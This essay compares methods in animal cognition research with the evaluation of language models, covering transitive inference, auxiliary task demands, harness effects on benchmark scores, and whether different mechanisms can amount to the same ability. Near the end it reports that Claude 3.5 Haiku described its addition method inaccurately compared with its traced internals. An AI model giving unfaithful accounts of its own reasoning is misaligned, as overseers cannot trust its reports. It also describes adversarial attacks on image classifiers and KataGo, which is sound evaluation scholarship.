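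They recommend the label "functional" to separate behaviour from mechanism. Adult meerkats, for example, give young pups injured prey to practise on, and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adults know what the pups know. A pigeon that picks B over D also shows functional transitive inference, whether it uses learned values or an ordered list.

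GPT-4o first answered simple questions about lettered items. It then received prompts listing the six neighbouring pairs from a seven-item series, joined by "bigger than" or ">", and had to answer questions about every possible pair. The items were animals in their true size order, animals in reverse order, or random strings of characters.

The last task copied the animal procedure. The researchers chose seven words with no natural order. On each trial GPT-4o picked one of two neighbours, and the next message told it whether it was correct. Each of the six pairs came up ten times, which made 60 training trials per run, and there were ten runs. The model learned each pair within three to five trials, after which the researchers tested it on new pairs. These are the accuracies in the manuscript they submitted to ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the work in 2025:

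| Task | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B against D | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Animals in true size order | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Random strings | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Animals in reverse size order | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Trial-based task | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Chance is 0.50, and the researchers treat 0.40 as roughly that. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a generalisable ability for transitive inference.

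The drop to 0.78 is poor evidence for this, because people have the same weakness. Russin and colleagues gave 50 people statements that put animals in a false order of weight and told them to answer from the statements. For pairs of animals that were not adjacent in that order, people gave the answer the statements implied 83% to 87% of the time when it was true, and 56% to 61% of the time when it was false.

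GPT-4o's accuracy also rose with distance in all six combinations of wording and items, which the researchers liken to the effect in animals. But their questions included the end items, and distant pairs are more likely to contain one. In a seven-item series, two of the five pairs that are two places apart include an end item, as do all the pairs five or six places apart. Accuracy may have risen with distance only because the model did better on pairs with an end item.

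### What changed in the trial-based task

The trial-based task removed the phrase "bigger than", but it also spread the premises over 60 exchanges. Forgetting probably didn't cause the failure, since GPT-4o stayed accurate on the training pairs and 60 short exchanges fit easily in its context window. But the model had to find the relevant pairs in a long transcript and combine them, whereas the earlier prompts listed all six pairs together. Such a demand can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

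Nothing in the trials shows that the seven words form an order, either. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. So a solver who knows only which word won each pairing has no logical reason to expect B to beat D. Animals aren't shown that the items form an order, but if they learn by adjusting values, they will prefer B to D anyway.

Geerts and colleagues trained networks whose results suggest why GPT-4o might fail on new pairs. Networks that learned one fixed order gradually, by adjusting their parameters, also chose correctly on new pairs. Other networks were trained on prompts that each gave a new order and asked about a pair already shown in the prompt. They learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer, so they had nothing to copy when the pair was new. GPT-4o's results look the same, since it quickly got the training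 pairs right but guessed on the rest. If it was copying, a pigeon may do better on this task partly because it learns more slowly. The networks had only two layers, though, so their results can't establish why a large model fails.

The manuscript also says that the test pairs avoided the ends of the series, but this is inconsistent with its report of chance performance at distances from two to six. With seven items, the furthest pair that avoids both ends is B and F, which are four places apart. If the test did include A and G, GPT-4o failed even when it only had to remember that A always won, so its problem was more basic than a failure of transitive inference.

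Two further versions of the task would help interpret the result. One would list the six pairs and mark only the correct word in each. The other would keep the 60 trials but say at the start that the words form an order. This hint might improve performance, since six of the seven language models that Geerts and colleagues tested did better when asked to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle, where an order can loop back on itself. Until someone runs these versions, the result supports only the narrower conclusion that GPT-4o could make transitive inferences from a list of stated comparisons but did not make them from this record of trial and error.

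### Newer models

*Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models* (Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer, 2025) tested two of OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models on chains of up to five comparisons between nonsense words. Both scored close to the maximum on "more than" and "less than" problems, and the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, still got 94% right when the comparisons came in random order. However, the basic problems ask about the two ends of the chain, so a model could answer them using the shortcut that the B against D test is designed to rule out.

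Russin and colleagues gave 22 open-weight models, ten of them reasoning models, scrambled statements about the heights of 11 people and asked only about the middle seven, to avoid the ends of the order. They also asked about orders the models already knew, such as countries by population, without giving any statements. When the models had to answer immediately, 15 of the 18 in this comparison showed the human pattern, doing better on distant pairs than on close ones in familiar orders but worse in new ones. Reasoning step by step improved their accuracy on the new orders, and they generally used more of it for distant pairs.

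The researchers also disabled parts of a model, Qwen3-32B, roughly as lesions disable parts of a pigeon's brain. When they erased the part of the internal representation that encodes an item's rank, the model got worse at familiar orders, but its accuracy after step-by-step reasoning did not fall. They then disabled 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, the components that select which earlier text to use. They chose the heads that drew most on the given statements. Accuracy after reasoning fell, while answers about familiar orders barely changed. The model therefore seems to have two largely separate ways of making the inference, and the evidence for this is more direct than the choices of hens or pigeons can provide.

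Neither study used the 60-trial task or included a leading closed model, so it is unknown whether a current reasoning model would pass where GPT-4o failed. Such a model could write out the six pairs from the transcript, link them into a chain and answer from it, so GPT-4o's 0.40 is a poor guide to how it would do.

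## Fair tests: when a wrong answer does not show a missing ability

The long transcript that may have made GPT-4o fail and the fever that spoiled the arithmetic exam are both auxiliary factors, demands or limits that are unrelated to the ability under test but can cause failure. Animal researchers have had to question both whether success shows an ability and whether failure shows its absence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that AI researchers are quick to question successes but rarely question failures.

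### Dogs and the moving container

Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. In a demanding test of it, called invisible displacement, an experimenter puts a toy in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the toy there, and then shows that the container is empty. By about age two, most children can work out where the toy is. Dogs often go to the wrong place. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recount in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that early studies concluded dogs could not track hidden objects. Later research found that the task was flawed because the dogs were following the container instead of the hidden reward.

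The best evidence for this comes from an easier test, visible displacement, which dogs are usually good at. Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014), in *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs*, found that the container made dogs do worse on this test too. If the container causes mistakes even there, a dog's mistakes in the harder test are weak evidence that it has forgotten the toy.

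The container's position can also lead a dog to the right answer. Some experiments in the early 1990s reported that dogs passed the invisible test, but later ones suggested that the dogs had been using the positions of the container and the experimenter as cues. A dog that goes to whichever screen the container ends up beside will pass only when that screen is the right one.

Another experiment removed the moving container but introduced a different obstacle. Each dog watched food go into one of two boxes at the ends of a beam, and then the beam turned. The dogs chose the right box 82% of the time after a quarter turn, but only 34% of the time, worse than chance, after a half turn. A half turn puts the empty box where the full one used to be, so the dog's memory of the old place conflicts with what it has just seen. When the beam stayed still and the owners walked the dogs halfway round it,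 the dogs were right 81% of the time. When a barrier hid the quarter turn, they did no better than chance (53%), so they were not simply smelling the food.

A dog could still pass the quarter-turn test by watching the box it had linked with food, without thinking of the food inside. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Zentall and Pattison, 2016) describes tests that involve no searching. Dogs looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through an object behind it than when it didn't. They also looked longer when an object seemed to have changed colour or size behind a screen. The second result might only show that a dog remembers what the object looked like. But a distracting container can't explain either result, and together with the search tests they make a reasonable case that dogs have object permanence.

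### Varying the conditions

Obstacles like the container are harder to find in comparisons between species. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, thought that some animals learn differently from others, but warned that such differences are hard to establish. In one of his examples, rats switched from a preferred food to a less preferred one work less well than rats that had the less preferred food all along. Goldfish switched from 40 worms to four did not show this effect. Fish may learn about rewards differently from rats, but it may also be that four worms are plenty for a goldfish, or that the fish were not hungry enough for the change to matter.

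Nobody can make a goldfish exactly as hungry as a rat, because there is no common unit of hunger. Bitterman's solution, called systematic variation, was to test each species across a range of conditions. An experimenter can test goldfish that are barely hungry, fairly hungry and very hungry. If hunger explains the difference, the slump should appear at some level of hunger. If it never appears, hunger becomes a poor explanation, even though nobody has matched the hunger of the two species. The method is still in use, and *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology* (Abramson, 2023) teaches it as a way to evaluate several explanations.

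However, the number of conditions grows quickly as factors are added. Testing every combination of five factors with four levels each requires 4⁵, or 1,024, conditions. Researchers therefore vary only the factors they have reason to suspect, and a critic can always name one they left out.

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail used this gap to argue that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. When one species did better than another, the task might have suited its senses, its body or its motivation. A monkey might beat a fish because it could see the test pictures more clearly or wanted the food more.

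Macphail's hypothesis is hard to believe when applied to goldfish and chimpanzees, but it is almost as hard to refute. This is a weakness, because a hypothesis compatible with nearly any result predicts very little. It is more useful as a challenge to anyone who claims a species difference to show that perception and motivation don't explain it. Bitterman's method is the obvious way to do this, by testing one factor at a time.

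### Ayumu's extra practice

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, could beat university students at a memory test. Five numerals flashed at scattered places on a touchscreen, and then white squares covered them. Ayumu and the students had to touch the squares in the numerical order of the digits underneath. When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, they did about equally well. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look at each numeral in turn, Ayumu still got about 80% of trials right and the students only about 40%.

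But Ayumu had practised with numerals on a screen for a long time, and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extended practice at the task, who then matched Ayumu's accuracy. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students, who did substantially better than Ayumu. The original comparison therefore could not show whether Ayumu's advantage came from better memory or more practice.

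The later studies remove the main reason for thinking that young chimpanzees have a special kind of memory that adult humans lack. They don't show that people have the better memory, because four volunteers willing to practise such a dull task may not be typical, and Ayumu is only one chimpanzee.

Training is harder to match between a person and a language model. The model may have read thousands of similar puzzles, while the person sees the format for the first time. But the person may get instructions and a practice round that the model doesn't, so matching won't always favour the model. An evaluator has to consider both what each subject had learned before the test and what it was given on the day.

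### Demands of the task

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. The most familiar is a task demand, an extra thing the subject has to do to show the ability.

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied a clear case in 2024. Suppose we want to know whether a model is sensitive to the difference between "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". We could show it both sentences, ask which is better, and have it reply "1" or "2". Alternatively, we could skip the question and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. A sentence's probability comes from adding up the model's predictions for each token in it:

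log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

The model passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total. Across models of different sizes, this direct comparison often gave better results than the question. To answer the question, a model has to understand a request for a judgment and connect the judgment to a number. A model could keep verbs in agreement in its own writing without being able to do that. Hu and Frank found that this extra demand masked the abilities of smaller models in particular.

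Millière and Rathkopf use this case to set out two conditions. A demand is genuine if it lowers performance, and it is auxiliary if it is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Giving a verdict on a sentence meets both. But direct comparison also has a weakness, because a model might prefer "child has" only for being a common pair of words. The evaluator still needs the kind of control that exposed Clever Hans, such as sentences in which the nearest noun agrees with the wrong verb.

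In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with one clause nested inside another, and found that people handled the difficult ones better. In "The dogs that the woman near the cars feeds are hungry", for example, the verb "feeds" has to agree with "woman", although "cars" is closer. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test items.

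Lampinen gave models a short prompt with a few examples, which was less help than the people had received. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those the people were given. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may not have been above chance on the hardest sentences at first. Examples of shallow nesting don't directly give away the answers for deeper nesting, and any objection that they taught the models the answer also applies to the people's training.

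Sometimes a human reader can't see the demand a test makes. Language models used to struggle to add large numbers, and Voudouris and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to tokenisation, which splits text into chunks called tokens. Suppose the software groups digits in threes, starting from the left. Then 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 45678 becomes 456 and 78. The token "456" stands for 4,560 in the first number and 45,600 in the second. A person who had to add numbers in this form, without seeing the separate digits, would make mistakes too.

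Grouping digits from the right splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, and 45678 into 45 and 678, so the tokens line up by place value. In 2024 Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits this way by putting commas in the numbers, and accuracy improved greatly. The commas don't supply any part of the answer, so the models must have been better at addition than their earlier scores suggested.

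### Limits on computation

A model can also fail because it can't do enough computation before it answers. A transformer runs its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits the computation it can do before the first word of its answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical results showing that it can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it gets another pass with each extra token and can use the steps it has already worked out. Similarly, a student who can't do a long multiplication in his head may get it right with pen and paper.

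Written reasoning changes the task as well as the amount of computation, because the model has to put its steps into words. An experimental model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) can do more computation without writing anything, by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and then needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few passes, the model favoured "jars", but after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The question was the same each time, so the difference came from the extra computation.

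This makes a low score at a small computing budget poor evidence that an ability is missing. But the amount of computation allowed needs a limit. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions", and if those conditions include unlimited time, blind search will often count as competence, just as someone who tries every combination will open a lock without knowing anything about the code. Results are more informative when they include the score at several budgets and how the model used the extra computation.

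### Interference inside the model

The third kind of factor is interference, in which one internal process disrupts another that could have completed the task. Millière and Rathkopf compare it to a bilingual child doing badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way.

The clearest example in AI comes from small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 7 = 4. In 2022, Neel Nanda and colleagues followed one of these networks through training. It first memorised the sums it saw. Then it gradually built a general method, but the memorised answers kept spoiling its results on new sums. It scored well on these only after further training had removed the memorised answers. The researchers could tell that the method was there earlier because they isolated the part of the network's output that came from it, and that part did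 better on new sums than the full output.

Networks can also contain more than one method for the same task. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found fully trained networks that ran several methods in parallel, and a cruder method could worsen the results of a better one.

It is debatable whether the half-trained network could "do" modular addition. Capability here means what a system can do under suitable conditions, and by that definition the network probably couldn't, since it gave good answers only after researchers had removed part of its output. It did contain a mechanism that would soon produce the capability, which would matter to someone forecasting its progress but not to a user who needed correct answers at the time.

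### The dispute over altered alphabets

These distinctions help us interpret Lewis and Mitchell's re-examination of a claim by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu. Altering the alphabet used in letter puzzles lowered the models' scores but hardly affected people's. For example, if an altered alphabet begins h, c, t, b, m, and "h c t" changes to "h c b", then "c t b" should change to "c t m", because the last letter moves one place along in both cases.

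Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that puzzles with altered alphabets also require counting. The ordinary alphabet is so common in training data that a model doesn't need to count, but with a new one it has to find each letter's position and count from there. Models of that period did this badly unless they could run code. Webb's team reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code could solve puzzles of this kind.

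Lewis and Mitchell had partly anticipated the objection by checking that the models could name the letters next to a given one in an altered alphabet. The models could therefore probably use the new order, at least to some extent. But the check doesn't show whether they could count several places while keeping track of the analogy. Millière and Rathkopf acknowledge that people have to keep track of places too, though people may find this easier because they can look back at the printed alphabet.

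So the task probably does demand counting, and the dispute is largely about whether that demand is auxiliary. If analogical reasoning means recognizing that two changes are alike, counting is a separate skill. But Lewis and Mitchell were asking whether the models' ability was general, and an ability that fails whenever the material requires counting is at least less general than the human one.

An experiment could settle part of this dispute by keeping the altered alphabet and varying the need to count. Some puzzles could involve only deleting a repeated letter, so that "h h c t" becomes "h c t", which requires no counting in any alphabet. Webb's explanation would be more plausible if the models solved these and failed only the puzzles that require counting, and less plausible if they failed both kinds. The dispute concerns GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation models, and difficulty with counting is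 a much weaker explanation for failure in a current model that can reason at length and run code.

### One model, two scores

The same question now arises with much stronger systems. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

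The scores differed because of the interface, which is everything between a model and a task, including memory and tools. Developers often call it a harness. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's models. The higher score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which used context-management features designed by OpenAI. These features control what stays in the context window as a long session fills it, for example by replacing old exchanges with a summary.

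The Standard score is the one to use for comparing models, and the foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure. It measures how well Astra plays with equipment that wasn't tailored to it. The Provider Adapter score is a better estimate of what Astra can do under suitable conditions. It is also closer in one respect to how people take the test, because they bring their own ways of remembering. However, it measures the model and OpenAI's features together. The harness can't play the games on its own, so the headline in The Next Web that the number "came from a harness, not the model" goes too far.

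A gap of 37.2 points suggests that managing the context is a real demand. Whether that demand is auxiliary depends on what we want the test to measure. If we want to know whether a system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, the demand is auxiliary, because losing the record of its early moves is like losing its notes. But if we want to know whether it can learn over a long session, deciding what to remember is part of the ability. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark is true with only one of the two interfaces.

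Bitterman's approach would be to switch on OpenAI's features one at a time and see which raise the score. Repeating the experiment with other companies' models, each with its own developer's features, would show how much of the gain is specific to Astra. Without those results, it would be unfair to compare Astra's 99.9% with another model's Standard score. It would also be a mistake to read the difference between Astra's own two scores as progress, because both are for the same model on the same day.

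### When to accept an excuse

Someone determined to defend a claim about an ability can find an excuse for any failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a result conflicts with a hypothesis, researchers can reject the hypothesis or blame a background assumption, such as the fairness of the test. Researchers who studied whether chimpanzees know what others can see blamed some of their negative results on unnatural or badly designed experiments. This excuse was useful because it led them to propose better controls. But if they had used it after every failure, no experiment could have counted against their hypothesis.

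The odds calculation from Clever Hans's case also shows how much an excuse for a failure can change the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dog without object permanence fails a test 90% of the time and a dog with it fails only 10% of the time. Each failure then divides the odds that the dog has the ability by nine. If a distracting container makes the able dog fail 90% of the time as well, a failure leaves the odds unchanged. A perfect excuse therefore removes the evidence against the ability but adds none for it. The looking tests mattered for dogs because they could provide that evidence.

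Blaming a failure on something other than a missing ability requires evidence beyond the failure itself. In the case of the container, the evidence is that it also misled dogs when the displacement was visible. Removing the obstacle should also restore performance without giving away the answer. Adding commas to a long number meets this requirement, but a hint that states a puzzle's rule gives too much away. Where it is unclear how much a change gives away, an evaluator can make the same change for a subject known to lack the ability. If that subject improves just as much, the improvement probably comes from the change itself and not from an ability that the original test hid.

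The excuse should also predict which items the subject will get wrong, and it is more convincing if its supporters state those predictions in advance. Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend "signature testing", in which researchers examine an animal's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes. In Singh and Strouse's work on addition, the models made mistakes in a regular pattern when the digits were grouped from the left. That pattern fits a systematic method applied to badly split numbers much better than it fits guessing. With a language model, researchers can sometimes also look for the interfering process directly, as Nanda's team did.

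Often nobody has this evidence, and a decision can't wait for it. How to treat a wrong answer then depends on the decision. A company that wants a model to add up its accounts should count wrong sums against the model, whatever caused them, unless the company can remove the cause. Someone judging whether a model could help to break into a computer network should be less reassured by a failure, because an attacker may find a better interface.

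## Whether a different mechanism can be the same ability

A pocket calculator works very differently from a schoolchild doing addition, but few people deny that it adds. They are less ready to say that a machine reasons, plans or understands other people. Some hold that a system has these abilities only if it works in roughly the way a person does. Others consider only how well it performs, and over how wide a range of problems.

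Part of the disagreement comes from the word "mechanism", which can mean the physical parts or the steps they carry out. Crows and apes solve similar problems with very different brains. Bumblebees can pull a string to get food, as a person might, but they seem to follow different steps than a person would.

### Crows, apes and their brains

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 324 million years ago. Most of a mammal's cerebral cortex is now a sheet with six layers, while much of a bird's forebrain consists of clusters of cells. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages arrive at a similar trait. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) argues that intelligence is an example, because corvids (the crow family) and parrots match great apes on a wide range of tasks. Ravens, for example, will turn down a small reward and choose a tool that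 gets them a larger one the next day.

In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens 15 tasks adapted from a set that chimpanzees and orangutans had already taken. The young ravens performed much like adult apes on tasks about quantities, causes, communication and learning from others, though not on spatial ones. The sample was small, and the two people who ran the tests had also raised the birds, so they could have given unintended cues.

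Even if the results hold up, they do not show that the birds think differently from apes. Güntürkün and colleagues believe that birds and mammals follow similar mental steps. Pigeons, like monkeys, find two quantities harder to tell apart when they are close in size. Young corvids learning to find hidden objects pass through the same stages as children and make the same mistakes.

Bird and mammal brains are also more alike than their anatomy suggests. *Conscious birds* describes a cortex-like arrangement of layers and columns in birds' brains, although only in the sensory areas. Birds have independently evolved a counterpart of the prefrontal cortex, one of several shared features that Güntürkün and colleagues suspect are hard to replace. Crows are therefore good evidence that complex cognition does not need a mammal's cortex. But given these similarities, someone who thinks the same ability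 requires human-like steps could still accept that crows have the same abilities as apes.

### Bumblebees and string

Bumblebees are a harder case for that person. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) put artificial flowers holding sugar water under a low transparent table, with a string attached to each. None of 291 untrained bees got the sugar water in their first five-minute attempt. The researchers then trained 40 bees by placing the flowers further under the table at each stage, and 23 learned to pull the string. Another 25 bees, kept in a small box, only watched a trained bee, and 15 of them could then pull the string themselves.

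The skill also spread. The team put one trained bee in each of three colonies and let the foragers visit the flowers in pairs. After 150 visits per colony, 54 of the 104 foragers could pull the string, while no foragers had learned to do so in three colonies without a trained bee. In one colony the skill kept spreading after the trained bee died.

To test whether the bees understood how the string was connected to the flower, the researchers gave some of them a coiled one. The first tugs on a coiled string straighten it without moving the flower. A bee that understood the connection would have a reason to keep pulling, but none of 27 bees that had watched a demonstration succeeded, though three of eight highly experienced bees did. Alem and colleagues concluded that watching had drawn the bees to the right place and to the string, and that the bees had then learned to pull by trial and error,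 repeating whatever brought the flower closer.

In *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave trained bees a choice between a string joined to a flower and a string with a gap. The bees chose the joined string 76% of the time, and other bees still preferred it when its colour was different from the one used in training. When the joined string was coiled, they chose at random. The researchers concluded that the bees had learned what a string joined to a flower looks like and were choosing strings that matched.

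These bees can use a straight string to get food, but they probably don't understand why it works. The picture-matching explanation also let the researchers predict that the bees would fail with a coiled string, which doesn't look like the strings they had learned. It is unclear whether crows understand string any better. In an earlier experiment that Wen and colleagues cite, no New Caledonian crow significantly preferred the connected string when it could not see the reward moving closer.

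### Functional teaching

A functional definition of an ability can be precise without making any claim about mechanism. *The cultural evolution of teaching* gives Caro and Hauser's functional definition of teaching. An animal teaches if it changes its behaviour only when an inexperienced animal is present, gains no immediate benefit from doing so, and helps the other animal learn more easily. Many psychologists use a stricter definition, which also requires the teacher to intend that the other learns.

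The meerkats that give young pups injured prey meet the functional definition. Their prey includes scorpions, whose stings can be deadly. Thornton and McAuliffe found in *Teaching in Wild Meerkats* (2006) that the adults respond to changes in the pups' begging calls. When the researchers played recordings of young pups, adults killed more of the prey, and when they played recordings of older pups, adults left more of it alive (Science News Explores, *Feeding School for Meerkats*).

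If an adult only follows the pups' calls, it will give live scorpions too early to a pup that learns slowly but has a mature voice. A teacher who tracked each pupil's skill would not make that mistake. Calling the behaviour functional teaching is accurate, but it doesn't justify predictions that depend on the adult knowing what the pup can do.

The functional definition also lets researchers compare very different species. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* reports evidence of teaching in ants but little in chimpanzees. If the definition had required intention, researchers would probably have excluded ants without studying them.

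### How a network adds

Researchers can examine a small neural network much more directly than a meerkat. The general method that Nanda's team found in the clock-face addition network turned out to be geometric. Their clock had 113 hours, but the method is easier to follow with 12, where 9 + 7 = 4:

1. The network turns each number into an angle, which it stores as a sine and a cosine. On a 12-hour dial each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 7 becomes 210°.
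2. It combines them to get the sine and cosine of the total angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The total is 480°, which is the same position as 120°, or 4 o'clock.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the total. The right answer scores 1, the maximum.

With one dial, the correct answer, 4, scores 1 and the wrong answers 3 and 5 score 0.87, so a small error could make the network choose one of them. The network therefore uses several dials that turn at different speeds and adds their scores. On a second dial, where each hour is 150°, 4 still scores 1 but 3 and 5 score −0.87. The total for 4 is then 2, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, 2 and 6, total 1.

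A person would work out that 9 + 7 is 16 and subtract 12. The network's method is nothing like that, but it is still a method, and it works for sums that were not in the training data. It is narrower than the person's method, because the network would need more training to switch to a ten-hour clock, whereas the person could switch at once.

Language models also do ordinary addition in unusual ways. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total at roughly 92. Another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

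When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens. This is a correct method that schools teach, but it does not match what the researchers found inside the model.

The trace, which is itself an approximation, also suggests that if the estimate is too far off, the last digit will still be right but the total will be wrong by ten, giving 85 or 105. A child who forgets to carry the 1 would also get 85, but not 105. An evaluator who relied on Claude's explanation would look for the wrong pattern of errors.

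### The charge of mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a general method for addition counts as competence even if no human uses it. They contrast it with a giant table of memorised sums, which couldn't solve a sum it didn't contain. They call the opposing attitude mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to treat any substantial difference from human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality, even when the model does as well as people or better.

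Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a place to start looking, but not as a requirement. They are answering the objection that it might seem the only suitable standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from human text. If the definition of an ability included being built like a human, no machine could have it, whatever the experiments showed.

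In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make a related argument against dismissing language models as "just next-token predictors". By the same logic, they say, evolution has made humans "just next-child producers". A simple training goal can produce a complicated system. This is a good reply to people who conclude from the training goal alone that models lack an ability, but it does not show which mechanisms the training produced. Hussain and colleagues would judge cognition mainly by observable behaviour, partly because behaviour is what affects the world.

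However, whether a mechanism is human-like matters in practice, because people are fairly good at predicting one another's failures. An employer knows that a tired accountant may copy a figure wrongly, but won't forget how to add because the accounts are printed on yellow paper. People learn this from long experience of themselves and others. That experience may not apply to a system that works differently, so the same test score gives less assurance about what the system will do next.

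### Altered images and lost games

Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, can fail in ways people don't expect. In the early 2010s researchers discovered that they could make an accurate classifier give a confident wrong answer by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Part of the reason seems to be that classifiers use faint patterns that people can't see. Many of these patterns do go with the right labels in ordinary photographs, so the classifier's usual success is not luck. But a person can't tell by looking at a picture whether the classifier will get it wrong.

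Training on altered pictures makes classifiers harder to fool. It usually reduces their accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat, and it helps mainly against the kinds of alteration that the training included.

By 2022, Go programs had been beating the best human players for years. That year, researchers trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponent learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo played on as if the ring were safe, although experienced human players can generally see the danger. A strong amateur later learned the technique and won without a computer's help during the games. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, but in 2024 researchers found that new attacks could still beat the strengthened versions they tested.

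KataGo can clearly play Go, but its victories over strong players had wrongly suggested that amateurs couldn't beat it. This supports the practical worry about unfamiliar mechanisms, though a mechanism doesn't have to be human-like to be familiar. Knowing how a system works helps people predict its failures, and human-likeness helps because people already know something about how such a system works. Wen and colleagues predicted the bees' failure from a mechanism quite unlike human reasoning about string. Being human-like doesn't prevent failures either. False statements about animals' weights misled people much as they had misled GPT-4o.

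### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. Tests given this name often measure something simpler. The ravens' "theory of mind" tasks tested whether they could follow a person's gaze and work out what the person was trying to do. Pika and colleagues kept the label so that they could compare the results with those of apes, but warned that gaze following is not theory of mind. *Position* suggests saying that a language model has "functional theory of mind" if it passes the usual tests but there is too little evidence about how it does so.

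Many of those tests are stories about characters with false beliefs, which a model might handle by recognising a familiar kind of story. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games instead. In one, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while the employer, an algorithm that adapts to the player, chooses whether to inspect. The player can simply learn how often the employer inspects, or can also consider how the employer will react to the player's past choices.

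Over 150 rounds, GPT-5, a 2025 model, earned about as much as the human players, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less. When the researchers asked these three to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, their earnings rose. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance, and DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance.

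Accurate predictions of the employer therefore can't explain those two gains. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so the new prompt may have helped partly by making the models harder to predict. A better score in a strategy game is not enough to show better reasoning about an opponent.

The study has stronger evidence than the scores. The researchers checked which of several mathematical descriptions of strategy best fitted the players' choices. They also had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against opponents of different sophistication, and found that it adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and outperformed people. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can model an opponent in such games, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5 does so as people do, or that it could tell when a friend was hiding her disappointment.

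### When the mechanism changes the claim

With 113 numbers there are only 12,769 possible sums, so an evaluator could test Nanda's network on all of them. If every answer were right, the claim "it adds these numbers correctly" would be true whatever the mechanism, even if the network had only memorised a table of answers.

Nobody can test a model's addition on every pair of ten-digit numbers, but a random sample is still informative. A model that gets one sum in a thousand wrong has only about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 in a row right, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. After such a run, an evaluator can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. This reasoning doesn't depend on the mechanism, but it assumes that future sums will resemble the sample. A company that wants a model to sort its post can test it on a random sample of that post, and has little reason to care whether the model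 reads letters the way a clerk does.

The assumption fails when someone is looking for the system's mistakes. KataGo's blunders were too rare in ordinary games to affect its record much, but an opponent that knew the trick could cause them repeatedly. The assumption is also doubtful when people use a system on work unlike the tests. In both situations, evidence about the mechanism can change how much the evaluator should claim. It may lower the estimate, as it did for the bees, or raise it. For example, finding a general method inside a model is a reason to expect right answers to sums that nobody has tested.

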